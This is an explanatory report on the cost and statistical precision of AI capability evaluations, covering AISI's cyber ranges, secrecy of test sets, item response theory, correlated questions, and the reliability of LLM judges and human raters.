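AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish.

Scoring has to capture partial success because most models stop partway through. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores a model by how many it reaches. The steps don't count as 32 separate questions, because a model that gets stuck early never attempts the later ones.

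In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

AISI warns that the range is easier than a well-defended network because it has no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. Both are among the features Ghanem had hoped ranges would include. Although this range took a lot of work, AISI still needs harder ones and is now building them with active defences.

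Neither the price of The Last Ones nor the number of hours spent building it has been published, but a government contract gives an idea of the scale. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to which AISI belongs, awarded a contract worth £999,600 for cyber range scenarios on company networks (DSIT, 2025). The notice lists the supplier as SpecOpsInc, of Seattle. This is probably SpecterOps, a security company that helped build The Last Ones, according to its *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026).

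The contract may therefore have paid for The Last Ones, but the notice doesn't name the range and refers to "scenarios" in the plural. Each of the range's 32 steps cost about £31,000 if all the money went to this range, and less if the contract also covered others.

The training company Hack The Box won another DSIT contract, worth £590,500, for scenarios on critical national infrastructure (DSIT, 2025). AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, would fit that description because it simulates an industrial control system, but this contract notice doesn't name the range either. Neither figure would include the work of AISI's own staff.

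Both notices list the same deliverables, which explain why the sums are so large. The supplier had to specify the network and the tasks, provide a working solution to each task, and write a program to grade the model's progress. It also had to supply human baselines and estimate how much expertise each task required. The table compares this with simpler items.

| What the evaluator needs | Multiple-choice question | Capture-the-flag task | Cyber range |
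|---|---|---|---|
| A system to attack | None | Usually one or a few connected machines | A network with several separate parts |
| A correct answer | One letter | The flag, plus a working solution | A working solution to every task |
| A way to score | Compare letters | Compare text | A program that tracks progress through the attack |
| Human time for one attempt | Usually minutes | Up to 12 hours in AISI's set | About 20 hours for The Last Ones, by AISI's estimate |

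At $1.25 to the pound, the larger contract would have bought more than 700 of the $1,722 questions in the earlier example. The questions would be the better purchase for measuring what a model knows about security, but they couldn't show whether it can complete an attack that takes dozens of steps, which AISI built its ranges to test.

### What secrecy costs

An evaluator may keep questions secret because they contain dangerous information, or to prevent contamination. Both are good reasons, but secrecy makes each question more expensive to check and lets fewer people use the result.

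WMDP, a public benchmark, got free help from outside readers in correcting its questions. According to a copy of the project's update notes on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes research software, the maintainers credited an outside reader in March 2024 when they fixed a fault in how the cybersecurity questions ordered their answer choices. In April, they removed some biology questions that had too little to do with misuse, crediting people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and cut some cybersecurity questions that were too long. The published counts fell from 1,520 to 1,273 in biology and from 2,225 to 1,987 in cybersecurity.

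At least two experts had already checked each of those questions, and problems remained. If the set had been secret, outsiders could not have pointed them out, so the evaluator would have had to pay for another round of review or leave the problems in. Sensitive material also makes reviewers harder to find, since each one has to be both qualified and trustworthy. An evaluator may therefore settle for one checker where a public project would use three.

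Secrecy can also rule out the cheapest form of screening, which is testing draft questions on current models. In the invented example, this saved $278 per question. Both DSIT notices say suppliers should not test the task details on any model with logging, meaning one whose operator records what users send. A supplier under this rule would have to run a model on its own machines, often a weaker one, or get a developer to agree not to keep records.

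Organisations that can't see one another's questions may also pay for the same work twice. Stotles' *AI Safety Institute*, a page from a company that tracks public contracts, shows that AISI ran a tender for its own automated tests covering the full range of relevant chemical and biological capabilities. OpenAI had its own private biology questions from Gryphon Scientific. Another Stotles listing, *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement*, describes a project to create non-public capture-the-flag tasks.

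Nobody outside these organisations can tell how much the sets overlap. If three evaluators each bought 200 similar questions at the earlier price of $1,389, they would spend about $834,000, while one shared set would cost $278,000. Some of the extra spending would be useful, because separate teams make different mistakes, so each set provides a check on the others, and a leak from one leaves the rest usable. NIST's programme of private datasets could let several organisations benefit from one set without making it public.

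Finally, outsiders may be unable to interpret a secret test's results. Epoch AI gives an example from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, which described a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for serious additional risk at five times that score, or 125%. No one could reach that threshold if the scale stops at 100%. Readers couldn't tell whether it did, because the report didn't give the range of possible scores.

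Publishing that range probably would not have helped anyone build a weapon. Epoch AI suspects that fear of spreading dangerous information explains only part of what companies leave out. It also notes that outsiders rarely learn how one company's model would do on another company's private test. An evaluator could withhold the questions but publish the scoring scale, the number of questions and the experts' scores. This would cost almost nothing and let more people use the result.

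## How much information each added question brings

At $1,389 each, another 200 biology questions would cost the evaluator about $278,000. The information they would add depends on how hard they are for the model and how much they repeat what the first 200 showed. Statisticians who work on educational tests have ways to estimate both.

### What one question shows about a model's ability

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that infer a test-taker's skill from right and wrong answers. It represents the skill as a position on a scale, called the latent ability θ. Researchers usually put zero at the average test-taker and make one unit the typical spread between test-takers. In the two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

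P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability around b. A model whose ability is one unit above b passes 73% of the time when a is 1 and 88% of the time when a is 2.

Fisher information is the precision that an item adds to the estimate of θ. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, give the general formula: take the slope of P as ability rises, square it, and divide by the variance of the mark, P(1−P). In the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1−P), so the information is

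a²P(1−P)

A question brings the most information when P, the model's probability of answering it correctly, is 50%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) gives this maximum as a²/4, where a is the question's discrimination, and a question reaches it when its difficulty equals the model's ability.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of passing (a = 1) | Information (a = 1) | Chance of passing (a = 2) | Information (a = 2) |
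|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 88% | 0.420 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 98% | 0.071 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 99.8% | 0.010 |

An item that is too hard for a model gives as much information as one that is too easy by the same distance. With a discrimination of 1, the evaluator would need about 1,100 items that are three units too easy to match 200 items at the model's level. Higher discrimination adds information only when the model's level is near the item's difficulty. For a model two units above that difficulty, an item with a discrimination of 2 is less informative than one with a discrimination of 1, because nearly every model at that level passes it.

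This is why a score near 100% can say little about ability despite its small standard error.

Real benchmarks contain many questions of the wrong difficulty. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed the answers of 29 models to 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Every model failed the same 85 questions, so a sixth of the set gave no information about how the models differed. This is probably partly because the organisers had deliberately kept questions that leading models failed. The remaining questions measured ability most precisely for models slightly below average and much less precisely for the strongest models, where an evaluator deciding about a new leading model needs precision.

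Cybersecurity tasks show a milder version of the problem. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 tasks on defending software, uses a simpler model in which every item has the same discrimination. On a task of median difficulty, the strongest group of AI agents had a 77% chance of success and the weakest group 42%. Information in this model is P(1−P), where P is the chance of success, so the median task gives about 0.18 for a strong agent and 0.24 for a weak one. On 66 of the tasks, even the strongest agent would probably fail more often than not, so the benchmark can still measure somewhat better agents.

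Discrimination varies even more. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Within each benchmark, discrimination varied about tenfold. Since information depends on the square of discrimination, the most discriminating items could give about a hundred times as much information as the least discriminating. These benchmarks mostly test whether models refuse harmful requests or tell the truth, so the spread may differ for questions that test specialist knowledge.

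An evaluator can't easily tell in advance which questions will discriminate well. Estimating an item's discrimination, a, takes answers from many models, and chance makes some items look better than they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half, or 68% when the researchers corrected for small samples. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, found that adding a discrimination parameter did not improve predictions for 172 models, probably because that was too few models. For planning, the evaluator can use an average information per item, written i below, and ask the specialists to aim for the right difficulty.

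### Precision and the square-root law

If items are independent once ability is taken into account, their information adds up. A set of n items gives n × i, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about

1 / √(n × i)

If each item gives 0.25 units of information, 200 items give a total of 50 and a standard error of 0.14 units of ability. With 800 items, the total is 200 and the standard error is 0.07. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many items.

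The same law holds for an ordinary score. Halving the 3.5-point standard error in the opening example would take 800 questions, and the extra 600 would cost about $833,000. Halving it again would take 3,200 questions and cost another $3.3 million.

The 201st question lowers the standard error by about 0.009 points, while the 801st lowers it by only about 0.001.

### Telling two models apart

An evaluator may also want to know whether a new model is better than the last one. This usually takes more questions than estimating a single score, because both scores are uncertain. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that would count as significant at the 95% level:

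minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The error variance here includes only errors that affect the two models differently. If each model answers a separate set of 200 questions and scores about 60%, each standard error is 3.5 points and the models' scores must differ by at least 9.6 points. If both answer the same 200 questions, an unusually hard batch lowers both scores, so much of the error cancels when the scores are compared. If the two models' marks have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the minimum difference falls to 6.8 points.

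A true difference of exactly that size would still go undetected about half the time, because the choice of questions can by chance make the observed difference smaller. The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, rather than 1.96, to be detected 80% of the time. The table gives all the differences in percentage points, for models that score about 60%.

| Questions | Minimum difference, separate sets | Minimum difference, same questions | True difference detected 80% of the time, same questions |
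|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 9.6 | 13.7 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| 400 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| 800 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,600 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Reliably detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 4,700 questions. Few specialist benchmarks are near that size, so a ranking that depends on one or two points usually means little. Even with 250 tasks and four attempts at each, the top four agents on CWE-bench (Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) had overlapping intervals. The overlap doesn't prove that they are equally good, and a task-by-task comparison might still show differences between some of them.

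*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable for evaluations of a few hundred items or fewer. For example, if a model answers all 60 questions in a set correctly, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true average had to be 100%. Yet a model with a true average of 95% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

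### When questions overlap

So far, we have assumed that each new question adds as much precision as the first. That requires local independence, meaning that once we know a model's ability, knowing whether it passes one question doesn't help us predict whether it passes another. The two-parameter model also implies that a model with higher ability has a better chance of passing every question. But *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that, in practice, models can differ systematically in which questions they do better on.

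A model that learned from an unusually large number of cell-culture protocols might pass most cell-culture questions but do worse on other biology questions. If a test happens to contain many cell-culture questions, the model's score will overstate its overall skill in biology, and adding more questions of that kind won't correct the error.

Statisticians look for this pattern in the residuals. A residual is the actual mark minus the fitted model's predicted probability of a correct answer. If that probability was 60%, a correct answer leaves a residual of 0.4 and a wrong one leaves −0.6. The residual correlation ρ is the average correlation between the residuals on different questions.

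Designers of educational tests call the problem local item dependence. They often check each pair of items with Yen's Q3, the correlation between the two items' residuals. According to *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), it is common to examine pairs above 0.2. In the student test that paper validates, two pairs exceeded 0.2 in absolute value, at 0.24 and −0.23.

Checking the correlations between pairs of questions is a good way to find near-duplicates, but a long test can lose a lot of precision even when no pair comes close to 0.2. A tiny average correlation adds up over the 19,900 pairs in a 200-question test or the 79,800 pairs in a 400-question test.

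To see how, suppose every item has the same information i. The estimate of ability depends on a sum of residuals, each multiplied by the item's discrimination. Each term in the sum has variance i, and each pair of correlated terms adds another 2ρi. With n(n−1)/2 pairs, the total is

variance of the sum = n·i + n(n−1)ρ·i = n·i × (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Raising ability by one unit changes the expected sum by n·i, so dividing by (n·i)² converts this into the variance of the ability estimate. The inverse of that variance is the information:

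information = n·i / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

When ρ is zero, the total information is n·i. When ρ is positive, the information levels off at i/ρ as the evaluator adds questions, and the effective number of questions, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), levels off at 1/ρ. For example, if ρ is 0.01, no number of questions can give more information than 100 independent ones, and the first 100 questions give about half of that.

The variance can also be split into two parts:

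variance = (1−ρ)/(n·i) + ρ/i

Adding items shrinks (1−ρ)/(n·i) towards zero but leaves ρ/i unchanged. Correlation therefore sets a minimum standard error, and the square-root law fails as the standard error approaches that minimum.

The same calculation applies to other repeated measurements. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one language model gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

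### Families of questions

Survey researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Interviewing four people in one household reveals less about a country's opinions than interviewing one person in each of four households. They measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which such grouping increases the variance. For groups of m, it is

1 + (m−1)r

where r is the correlation within a group. Test questions also come in groups when several use the same laboratory procedure, passage or piece of software.

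Qiu tested how well this formula predicts the spread of real scores. GSM-Symbolic turns school mathematics questions into templates and changes the names and numbers to make new versions. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 questions and scored one small mathematics model's answers to them. When each question came from a different template, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between sets. When the 100 questions came from only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. Results on questions from the same template had a correlation of 0.74, so a second version of a question added little information.

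An evaluator who ignored the templates would not have noticed the extra uncertainty from the width of the ordinary 95% interval. That width was about the same for both kinds of set, but with ten templates the interval contained the true value only 51% of the time. The textbook formula also underestimated the increase in spread by 13% to 21% until Qiu adjusted for the templates coming from a small, fixed pool.

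Tasks from the same source don't always overlap this much. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, and the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Even so, forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random. Part of the correlation arose because some repositories have harder tasks than others. When Qiu controlled for difficulty, the typical correlation dropped from 0.034 to 0.012. Correlations between raw marks therefore can't be compared directly with correlations between residuals, which already allow for each item's difficulty.

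*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is at the other extreme, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The average correlation between questions on the same rule was 0.896, so the whole benchmark provided only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widened a 95% interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5, too wide to separate three leading models that scored within a point of one another.

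OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 procedures. Nobody outside the company knows how strongly results on questions about the same procedure are correlated. In the worst case, the three questions would be complete duplicates, the 156 questions would count as 52, and the standard error of Astra's score would rise from 3.9 points to 6.7. The score would still be four standard errors above OpenAI's threshold, so overlap between questions on the same procedure can't explain why Astra passed.

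### The attempt to measure ρ on Omni-MATH

The design effect works best when the groups are obvious. In most expert-written sets they are not, so an evaluator needs the average ρ over all pairs of questions. An informal 2026 project posted on an online forum tried to measure this for Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, using about 1,000 of them and the answers of 70 models. The author calls the project a "speedrun" and the write-up messy, but it directly addresses how quickly the returns to adding expert questions diminish.

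The answer changed greatly with the method.

| Method | Estimate of ρ | Maximum effective items |
|---|---|---|
| Correction based on the wrong count | 0.0391 | about 26 |
| Bias measured from the data | 0.0019 | about 518 |
| Pairs weighted by their information | 0.0013 | about 746 |
| Slope fitted to the whole dataset | 0.0008 | about 1,263 |

The estimate of 0.0391 was wrong because the author corrected for bias using the number of models instead of the number of questions. The correction is needed because a model's ability and its residuals both come from the same answers, so the residuals partly cancel. Even if all the questions were independent, their average correlation would come out slightly negative, at about −1/(n−1) for n questions.

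With 1,000 questions, the standard correction is about 0.001, which is larger than the final estimate of ρ, so small errors in the method can change the result a lot. The author attributes the steady fall in successive estimates to chance and stresses how much they changed.

The author got 0.0008 by using the formula in reverse. If the formula is correct, the ratio of the information independent questions would give to the information the real ones give should rise in a straight line as questions are added, with a slope of about ρ. The ratio did rise in a straight line, which surprised the author. The resulting curve also matched the measured information, but this is only a modest check because both came from the same data.

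A good fit also doesn't show why the questions are correlated. Qiu's example is MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, grouped by subject and difficulty. The design-effect formula predicted the spread of scores fairly well when the mix of groups changed from one draw to the next. But the extra spread disappeared when Qiu kept the mix fixed, so a better-balanced sample would have removed it.

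The Omni-MATH calculation relies on several assumptions, and the author openly describes some of them as weird or false:

- Every question gives the same amount of information.
- How strongly two questions are correlated has nothing to do with how informative they are.
- The correlation measured across 70 different models also applies to the uncertainty about one model. The author imagines a "random LLM" that turns into a different model each time someone uses it.

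The assumption about the 70 models worries me most, because an evaluator usually wants to know about one model, whose strengths may be more or less uneven than the group's.

Someone planning a new benchmark would want to know ρ before paying for 1,000 questions, so the author tried to estimate it from random subsets. The estimate from 200 questions, 0.0015 ± 0.0010, was too noisy to plan with. The estimate was 0.0010 ± 0.0006 with 400 questions and 0.0012 ± 0.00025 with 800. The author's analysis suggests that a better estimate from only 200 questions would require testing many more models.

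Other benchmarks may have much higher correlations. Li, Tang and their co-authors report average values of Yen's Q3 for five older benchmarks, using thousands of models. The averages ranged from 0.002 on GSM8K to 0.011 on both ARC (science questions) and TruthfulQA. They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, because at most about 2% of question pairs exceeded 0.20.

That is more reassuring about duplicates than about precision. With 0.011 in the formula, ARC's 839 questions count as about 82 independent ones, and adding more similar questions could never raise that above 91. GSM8K's 1,306 questions count as about 362. These estimates are rough because they assume equally informative questions and use averages that may still contain some bias, but they suggest that Omni-MATH's 0.0008 could be unusually low.

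### What the correlation does to the evaluator's plan

If ρ for the evaluator's biology questions were 0.0008, as on Omni-MATH, the returns would diminish like this:

| Questions | Effective questions | Value of the next question, compared with the first | Standard error at a score of 60% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 173 | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| 400 | 303 | 0.57 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 556 | 0.31 | 2.1 |
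| 2,000 | 770 | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 1,250 | 0 | 1.4 |

The next question adds as much information as (1−ρ)/(1 + (n−1)ρ)² independent questions, where n is the number of questions already in the set and ρ is the average correlation between results on any two of them. The cost of a question doesn't fall in the same way, so at 1,000 questions the evaluator pays full price for less than a third of the information an independent question would bring.

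This raises the number of questions needed in the opening example, where about 370 independent questions would have put the whole 95% interval above the experts' 55%. With ρ at 0.0008, the interval on 400 questions runs from 54.5% to 65.5%, which still includes 55%, and the evaluator would need about 520 questions. If the threshold were 58%, about 2,300 independent questions would be enough, but with this ρ no number would be, because the interval always extends at least about 2.7 points on either side.

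Halving the standard error also becomes more expensive. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which deals with people's ratings of AI answers, gives a formula for the number of correlated observations needed to match n₀ independent ones:

n₀(1−ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

By this calculation, an evaluator with 200 test questions would need about 1,540, instead of 800, to halve the standard error. The questions added to the original 200 would cost about $1.86 million instead of $833,000. Adding still more questions could not halve the standard error again.

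All of this depends heavily on ρ, which the evaluator doesn't know. The next table shows how much information the second batch of 200 questions would add at different values of ρ. The values 0.0005 and 0.0025 are one standard deviation below and above the estimate from 200 Omni-MATH questions.

| ρ | Effective questions in the first 200 | Effective questions in all 400 | Cost per effective question added |
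|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 400 | $1,389 |
| 0.0005 | 182 | 333 | $1,830 |
| 0.0008 | 173 | 303 | $2,130 |
| 0.0025 | 134 | 200 | $4,170 |
| 0.011 | 63 | 74 | $24,100 |

At 0.0005, the second batch is only moderately worse value than the formula for independent questions suggests, but at 0.011 it is close to worthless. An evaluator might not be able to tell from a pilot of 200 questions which case applies.

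### Why new topics help

The evaluator can change ρ when adding questions to the first batch. As an invented example, suppose the first 200 questions cover 50 laboratory procedures, four on each, with a correlation of 0.3 between questions on the same procedure and none between questions on different procedures. The design effect is 1.9, so the 200 questions give as much information as about 105 independent ones.

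If the specialists write four more questions on each of the same 50 procedures, the second batch adds 24 effective questions, bringing the total for all 400 to 129. If they cover 50 new procedures instead, the second batch adds 105 at the same price per question, bringing the total to 211.

New procedures help because they lower the average ρ. Only pairs of questions on the same procedure are correlated, and adding procedures makes those pairs a smaller share of all pairs. In the example, ρ falls from 0.0045 to 0.0023 if the new questions cover new procedures, and rises to 0.0053 if they don't. The ceiling of 1/ρ applies only as long as new questions overlap with the old ones as much as the old ones overlap with one another.

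Whether repeated topics matter also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If those 50 procedures were the only ones of interest, a model's special skill at one of them would be part of what is being measured, and more questions on them would keep improving the estimate. The floor appears when the 50 procedures are used to represent biology as a whole.

A new subject label doesn't guarantee new information, though. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) calculates how many separate patterns of strength and weakness a benchmark reveals among models. The result is 1 if every task ranks the models the same way. MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, covers 14 subjects from biology to economics, but the result for its subject scores was only 1.1. A benchmark of practical coding tasks revealed far more patterns, though its designers gave it only one label. Sha and Zhao conclude that differences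 in task structure matter more than differences in topic.

The results for Humanity's Last Exam are similar. Sharma and colleagues found that questions from the same subject had almost the same residual correlation as questions from different subjects, so moving to a new subject probably won't reduce ρ much. But subject labels like "biology" may be too broad to reveal overlap between questions on narrower topics. Two questions about the same failed virus culture, for example, could still overlap a great deal.

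### Biology and cybersecurity remain unmeasured

There seems to be no published estimate of ρ for a specialist test in biology or cybersecurity. The analysis of Humanity's Last Exam comes closest in biology, since it included 122 questions on biology and medicine. But its average residual correlations were about −0.46, far below the lowest true average possible among 428 questions, which is about −0.002. Sharma and colleagues attribute the negative values to how their method handles right-or-wrong marks. The comparison between subjects may still hold, but the figures aren't usable as estimates of ρ.

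For cybersecurity, *CWE-bench* uses a model that assumes tasks are independent once ability is taken into account, so the model can't be used to measure how much they overlap. SWE-bench's tasks are at least about software, but repairing a program is different from attacking a network.

Specialist biology questions could well be more correlated than olympiad problems. Several may depend on the same unpublished trick, or come from the same small group of writers. A safety filter might also make a model refuse a whole family of virology questions, which would then all get the same mark whether the evaluator counts refusals as failures or successes. But when a question requires the model to judge every statement correctly, the model can fail in many separate ways, which could make the results less correlated. We can't determine which effect is larger from mathematics alone.

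Better estimates would require each model's answer to each question, not just its total score. Jiang and colleagues argue for releasing such data routinely and have started a public repository for it, OpenEval. Developers of private biology tests could publish the marks for each question without the questions themselves, or calculate ρ and publish only that.

When questions fall into clear families, an evaluator may need much less data to start. On SWE-bench, Qiu used the results of ten earlier systems to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary, and the results of three worked nearly as well. An evaluator who has run a few models on the first 200 questions could make a similar prediction, provided the specialists recorded which procedure each question came from.

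## Errors that more questions do not reduce

The score could mislead even if the evaluator picks a new procedure for every question, so that the results hardly overlap, and experts have corrected every faulty answer. The marker may be too generous, and another prompt might have drawn better answers from the model. Answering questions about a virus culture is also different from keeping one alive. These errors stay the same size when the evaluator adds more questions of the same kind and marks them in the same way.

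If these errors are unrelated to which questions happened to be in the set, the typical total error is

√(s² + B²)

where s is the standard error from the choice of questions and B is the typical size of everything else. More questions shrink s but leave B alone. The table shows the total error in percentage points for a model that scores about 60%, with invented values of B.

| Questions | B = 0 | B = 4 | B = 8 |
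|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

In the earlier example, another 200 questions cost about $278,000. They reduce the total error by 29% if B is zero, but by only 4% if B is 8 points. The usual confidence interval is based only on s, so it would narrow around a score that might be far from the true value.

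### When a model marks the answers

A program can mark a multiple-choice question or check a flag, but when a model answers in its own words, someone has to decide whether the answer is good enough. Evaluators often use an LLM judge for this, a language model that scores another model's answers.

Judges can disagree a great deal. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, and used the same five as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged 7.91 out of 10 with GPT-5.2 as judge and 9.62 with Gemini 3 Flash. The 95% intervals were only about 0.13 points either way because they did not account for the choice of judge.

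A difference that large could decide whether a model passes a fixed threshold. It matters less when comparing two models, since a judge that is equally strict with both leaves their ranking unchanged. But judges also favour some models over others. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it marked the answers itself, though the five judges together ranked it last.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Atul Anand used 350,000 judgments to measure how much this favouritism limits a benchmark. Nine judges marked answers from 42 systems on a scale of 0 to 5. Each system was a model with a particular prompt setup. The questions came from three public benchmarks of open-ended answers, and Anand added a fourth set chosen because systems differed on them.

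The analysis uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that the method splits the error in a score by source, such as raters, questions and occasions. Researchers can then work out which combination of these would make the score most reliable.

Reliability here is the share of the variation in systems' scores that other judges and other questions would also show:

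reliability = σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + error variance)

If each judge marks each answer once, the error variance is

σ²(system × question)/n + σ²(system × judge)/k + σ²(rest)/(n·k)

where n is the number of questions and k the number of judges. The first term comes from systems finding different questions hard, and the middle one from judges favouring different systems. With one judge and an unlimited supply of questions, only the middle term remains, so reliability can never exceed

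σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

Adding questions doesn't reduce the error from a judge's taste for one system's style, because that taste affects every answer the judge marks. The error is as large in an average over 10,000 answers as in an average over 30. Adding a second judge helps because the two judges' different tastes partly offset each other.

| Set of questions | Limit for one judge, from all nine | Limit for one judge, from six current models | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 questions (nine / six) |
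|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |

The limit of 0.600 on MT-Bench means that the variance from favouritism was two-thirds as large as the variance between systems. Researchers often ask for a reliability of 0.8, which none of the four sets can reach with one judge from the group of nine.

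The columns for six judges are the fairer test because they exclude a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a copy of another judge that Anand reached through a different provider. In those columns, three of the four sets are above 0.8 and MT-Bench is just below. However, the 42 systems ranged from 2024 models to the latest ones. When Anand kept only ten leading models, the differences between systems shrank on most of the sets, so one judge would probably be less reliable at separating closely matched systems.

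### What a second judge is worth

Adding questions can make up for having fewer judges, but only within limits. Under MT-Bench's own marking instructions, Anand found that a reliability of 0.75 takes either two judges with 30 questions or one judge with 77, and 0.78 takes either three judges with 30 questions or one judge with 209. One judge can't reach 0.80 with any number of questions, because reliability with a single judge has an upper limit of 0.798.

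If specialists had to write the extra 47 questions at $1,389 each, the questions would cost about $65,000. Adding a second judge requires only some more model calls.

Better marking instructions cost even less. MT-Bench's instructions use a scale from 1 to 10 and give judges reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. When Anand used these instructions instead of a general rubric, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same material, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. An evaluator whose specialists already write a full solution to each question can give that solution to the judge.

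The limit rises to nearly 1 when judges pick the better of two answers. Anand estimated it at 0.986 for this format, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000 based on 11 systems. The low limits in the table therefore apply to marking single answers against a rubric, not to LLM judges in general. But when judges compared two answers, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often if its answer came first, so the evaluator has to show each pair in both orders to offset this bias.

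None of these figures comes from expert biology questions that a judge marks right or wrong. Judges probably disagree less when they have a specialist's answer to compare against than when they give marks out of five. However, Anand's formula leaves out a judge's overall strictness, which cancels when two systems are compared. When a system is compared with a fixed threshold, that strictness remains as an additional source of error.

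Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the work among several judges, which takes no more judge calls than using one. They tested this with five answers to each MT-Bench question. A single judge picked a different winner from the full panel of judges 51% of the time, and rotating judges did so 20% of the time.

Rotating judges can't correct a mistake they all share. In a test on article summaries, Anand raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959 by adding articles and judges. The rank correlation between the judges' results and those of three human experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. The judges then agreed closely with one another but still often disagreed with the experts.

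### More questions or more human raters

Human raters have their own preferences too. In the same test, experts disagreed about which systems were better about three to five times as much as the LLM judges did, relative to the differences between systems. People also cost more per rating, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more questions and more raters per question.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes how Google Research simulated this choice. The researchers used datasets in which several people had rated the same comments or conversations for qualities such as toxicity. They created two artificial models, one slightly worse at matching the human ratings, and tested which way of spending the budget detected the difference most reliably.

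When a model only had to match the majority's answer, adding items helped more than adding raters. When it had to match the whole range of opinion, more raters helped, and a reliable result often took more than ten raters per item. With a good split between items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

A question about a failed experiment should have one right answer, so the result for majority answers is more relevant to the biology evaluator. That result favours more questions. But the original simulation treated all ratings as independent, while in practice one person rates many items and brings the same leanings to each. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. On comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect the worse model by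 its accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

The same problem affects human baselines. OpenAI's threshold for ProtocolQA came from 19 scientists. Suppose that scientists' true scores typically differ from their average by 15 points (an invented figure). The average of 19 scientists then has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which can be reduced only by testing more scientists, not by asking each of them more questions.

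### Prompts and tools

The evaluator also chooses the prompt, the tools and the scaffold (the software that runs a model through several steps), and a different choice might change the score. Anand found that the prompt setup accounted for 56% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench and 26% on Arena-Hard, but none on the set chosen to separate systems. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that switching between three common styles of prompt added little variance compared with other sources.

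*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined whether models keep their relative positions on safety tests when the scaffold or the benchmark changes. It estimated reliability at 0.251, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. More than half of the variance came from models doing better on some benchmarks than on others.

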